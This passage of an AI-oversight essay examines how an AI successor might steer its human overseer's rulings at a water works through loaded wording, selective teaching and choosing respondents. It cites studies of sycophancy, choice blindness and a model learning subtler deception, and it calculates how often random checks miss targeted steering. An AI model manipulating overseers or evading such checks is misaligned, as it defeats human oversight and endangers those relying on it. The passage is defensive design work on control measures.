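More recent work has examined how readily people accept altered versions of their own answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain why. In 200 trials, the page that asked for reasons showed the response they had rejected and called it their choice. People missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and some explained the merits of the response they had rejected. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which secretly reversing people's political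 answers shifted how they intended to vote, so misreporting a person's ruling can change their view as well as the record of it.

A language-model parent might be better at noticing a swap but worse at resisting pressure. When Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had made the opposite choice, nine accepted this in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in 4 to 33 per cent. But when Wu described their choice correctly and pressed them to change it, the typical model gave way 91 per cent of the time. The models were also easier to mislead when their first preference was weak, as a parent's opinion of breakdown products would be. Four accepted the false account significantly more often if their first answer had contained no reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5 to 52 per cent. This is an argument for making the parent record its reasons with every ruling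 and keeping that record where the successor can't edit it.

Friendly models may also be too ready to say yes. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports a comparison in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. It also describes an experiment in which training five models to respond more warmly led them to make more factual errors and agree more often with false beliefs.

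*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures separately whether a model can steer people and whether it tends to, in conversations about public policy, finance and health in three countries. Wu cites research showing that language models can be substantially persuasive about politics, but this doesn't show whether a successor would use that ability on its overseer. None of these experiments tested an agent asking about a constraint, so the reasons to expect manipulation there are mainly the incentive and what models have learned from training in other settings.

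### Changing what the successor gains

Designers can remove some of the incentive by rewarding the successor for getting accurate answers instead of approvals. They could ask a sample of its questions again in neutral wording, without the successor's involvement, and reward it when the two answers match. In the example above, the answers always match if the successor used neutral wording but only 60 per cent of the time if it used loaded wording, so training would favour neutral wording. This depends on the second answer being right. If the overseer has already adopted the successor's view, or doesn't understand breakdown products, the two answers can match and both be wrong.

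*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a test of a different idea. A model checks simple sums, and each training example has a label for how much its evaluator rewards agreement with the user. All the evaluators in training are fairly suggestible. The hypothesis is that the model will agree with fewer wrong answers when it is deployed with a label for an evaluator who isn't suggestible at all. This might help, but it teaches the model to pay attention to how suggestible an evaluator is, and the model in the 2024 experiment used that kind of information to choose its targets. I'd want to see how such a model behaves when the overseer's replies suggest that the label is wrong.

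### Taking choices away from the successor

A fixed question form gives the successor little control over the wording, but the form itself can lead the respondent. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to use this effect for a good purpose: getting people who compared a simulated vehicle's routes to apply a particular standard, such as the total reward on a route or how close the vehicle's decisions came to the best possible ones. In one experiment, changing only the question moved answers towards the intended standard, though the effect was significant only for some standards in some settings. At the water works, "Did this release turn out well?" and "Was this a sound decision?" could get different answers about the same tank. Operators should therefore test a form on cases with known answers before they adopt it.

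Somebody still has to fill in the form, and a form with spaces only for the 40 listed substances has no place to describe a breakdown product. Adding a free-text box would provide one, but it would also give the successor back much of its control over the wording.

A separate process could choose the cases, their order and the respondent. This would prevent the successor from leaving out awkward cases or looking for the most agreeable respondent, as long as the process has its own measurements and no stake in the releases. But the successor may find another way to get the same result. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all, which was harder to detect. If the works checked only the successor's questions, training could lead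 it to steer respondents through its routine reports instead.

Several respondents are useful only if their mistakes differ. Suppose the loaded wording gets a yes from each overseer 80 per cent of the time when a release is forbidden, and the overseers answer independently. The result depends heavily on how the works combines their answers:

| Approval needed | Chance that a forbidden release gets through |
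|---|---|
| One overseer, asked alone | 80% |
| Any one of three | 99% |
| A majority of three | 90% |
| All three | 51% |

A majority vote does worse than one person here, because the wording biases everyone in the same direction. It would be better to give the overseers different wordings, written by different people, and to treat disagreement as a reason to hold the water. The successor also shouldn't be able to replace an overseer who said no.

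Random checks work well against crude steering. In the running example, asking a neutral question reverses 44 per cent of the approvals won by loaded wording, so asking again neutrally about five of those approvals has about a 95 per cent chance of exposing the problem. The operators should also check releases that the successor never asked about. If it never asked about the thirty, a random sample of 50 from its 1,000 planned releases would have about a 79 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The check can protect the river only if it happens before the release, and the person who answers shouldn't have discussed the case with the successor.

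Steering aimed at a few people is harder to catch. If it affects only 2 per cent of conversations, a random sample of 50 will include none of them more than a third of the time. Overall statistics may not reveal it either. Williams and colleagues found that scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often barely changed after harmful training, and that adding safety data improved the scores without reducing the harm much. Wu trained models to predict people's preferences and found that swapping 10 per cent of the labels lowered their accuracy by less than one percentage point. Swapping the 30 per cent of labels where the choice was closest did far more damage than swapping the clearest 30 per cent. The works should therefore concentrate its checks on disputed water, where a little steering can do the most harm.

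### Explaining without persuading

Even with these measures, the successor still has to explain things to the overseer. She can't rule on breakdown products until she understands what they are, and the better the successor explains them, the more it may change her mind. Arbital lists this among the open problems for AI that carries out limited tasks. The AI has to explain things well to its programmers without treating them as part of what it optimises. If it searches for whatever makes people report that they understand, it may find something that only makes them feel they do.

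Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that the obvious way to prevent manipulation, making the AI indifferent to what people end up believing, would also make it bad at explaining. To teach something new and unintuitive, an AI has to care whether the listener understands, notice where she is confused, and look for a better explanation. This is a kind of optimisation of her beliefs, which are closely connected to what she wants.

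Byrnes also discusses a stopgap from Max Harms, which would penalise an AI for any change in people's values relative to what they would have been had it done nothing. But true information can change what people want, which is the reason to tell the overseer at the water works about breakdown products. Comparing her answer with what she would conclude after unlimited reflection seems like a better test, but Byrnes doesn't know how to train an AI to aim for that. He suspects that the everyday distinction between advising and manipulating depends on a confused picture of free will, and that the distinction may have no precise version.

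The water works may not need a precise line between teaching and persuading, because it can test the overseer's understanding separately from her ruling. After the successor's explanation, she could try to pick out which tanks contain breakdown products, or predict which fish will recover in clean water. Anyone can check her answers, and she can get them right whether she then forbids or allows the release. If the designers reward the successor for her score on this test and never for her decision, it has a reason to teach her and much less reason to persuade her.

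The successor could still teach selectively, explaining thoroughly how quickly breakdown products disappear but barely mentioning what they do to fish. Someone other than the successor should therefore write the test, and it should cover facts that count for and against the release.
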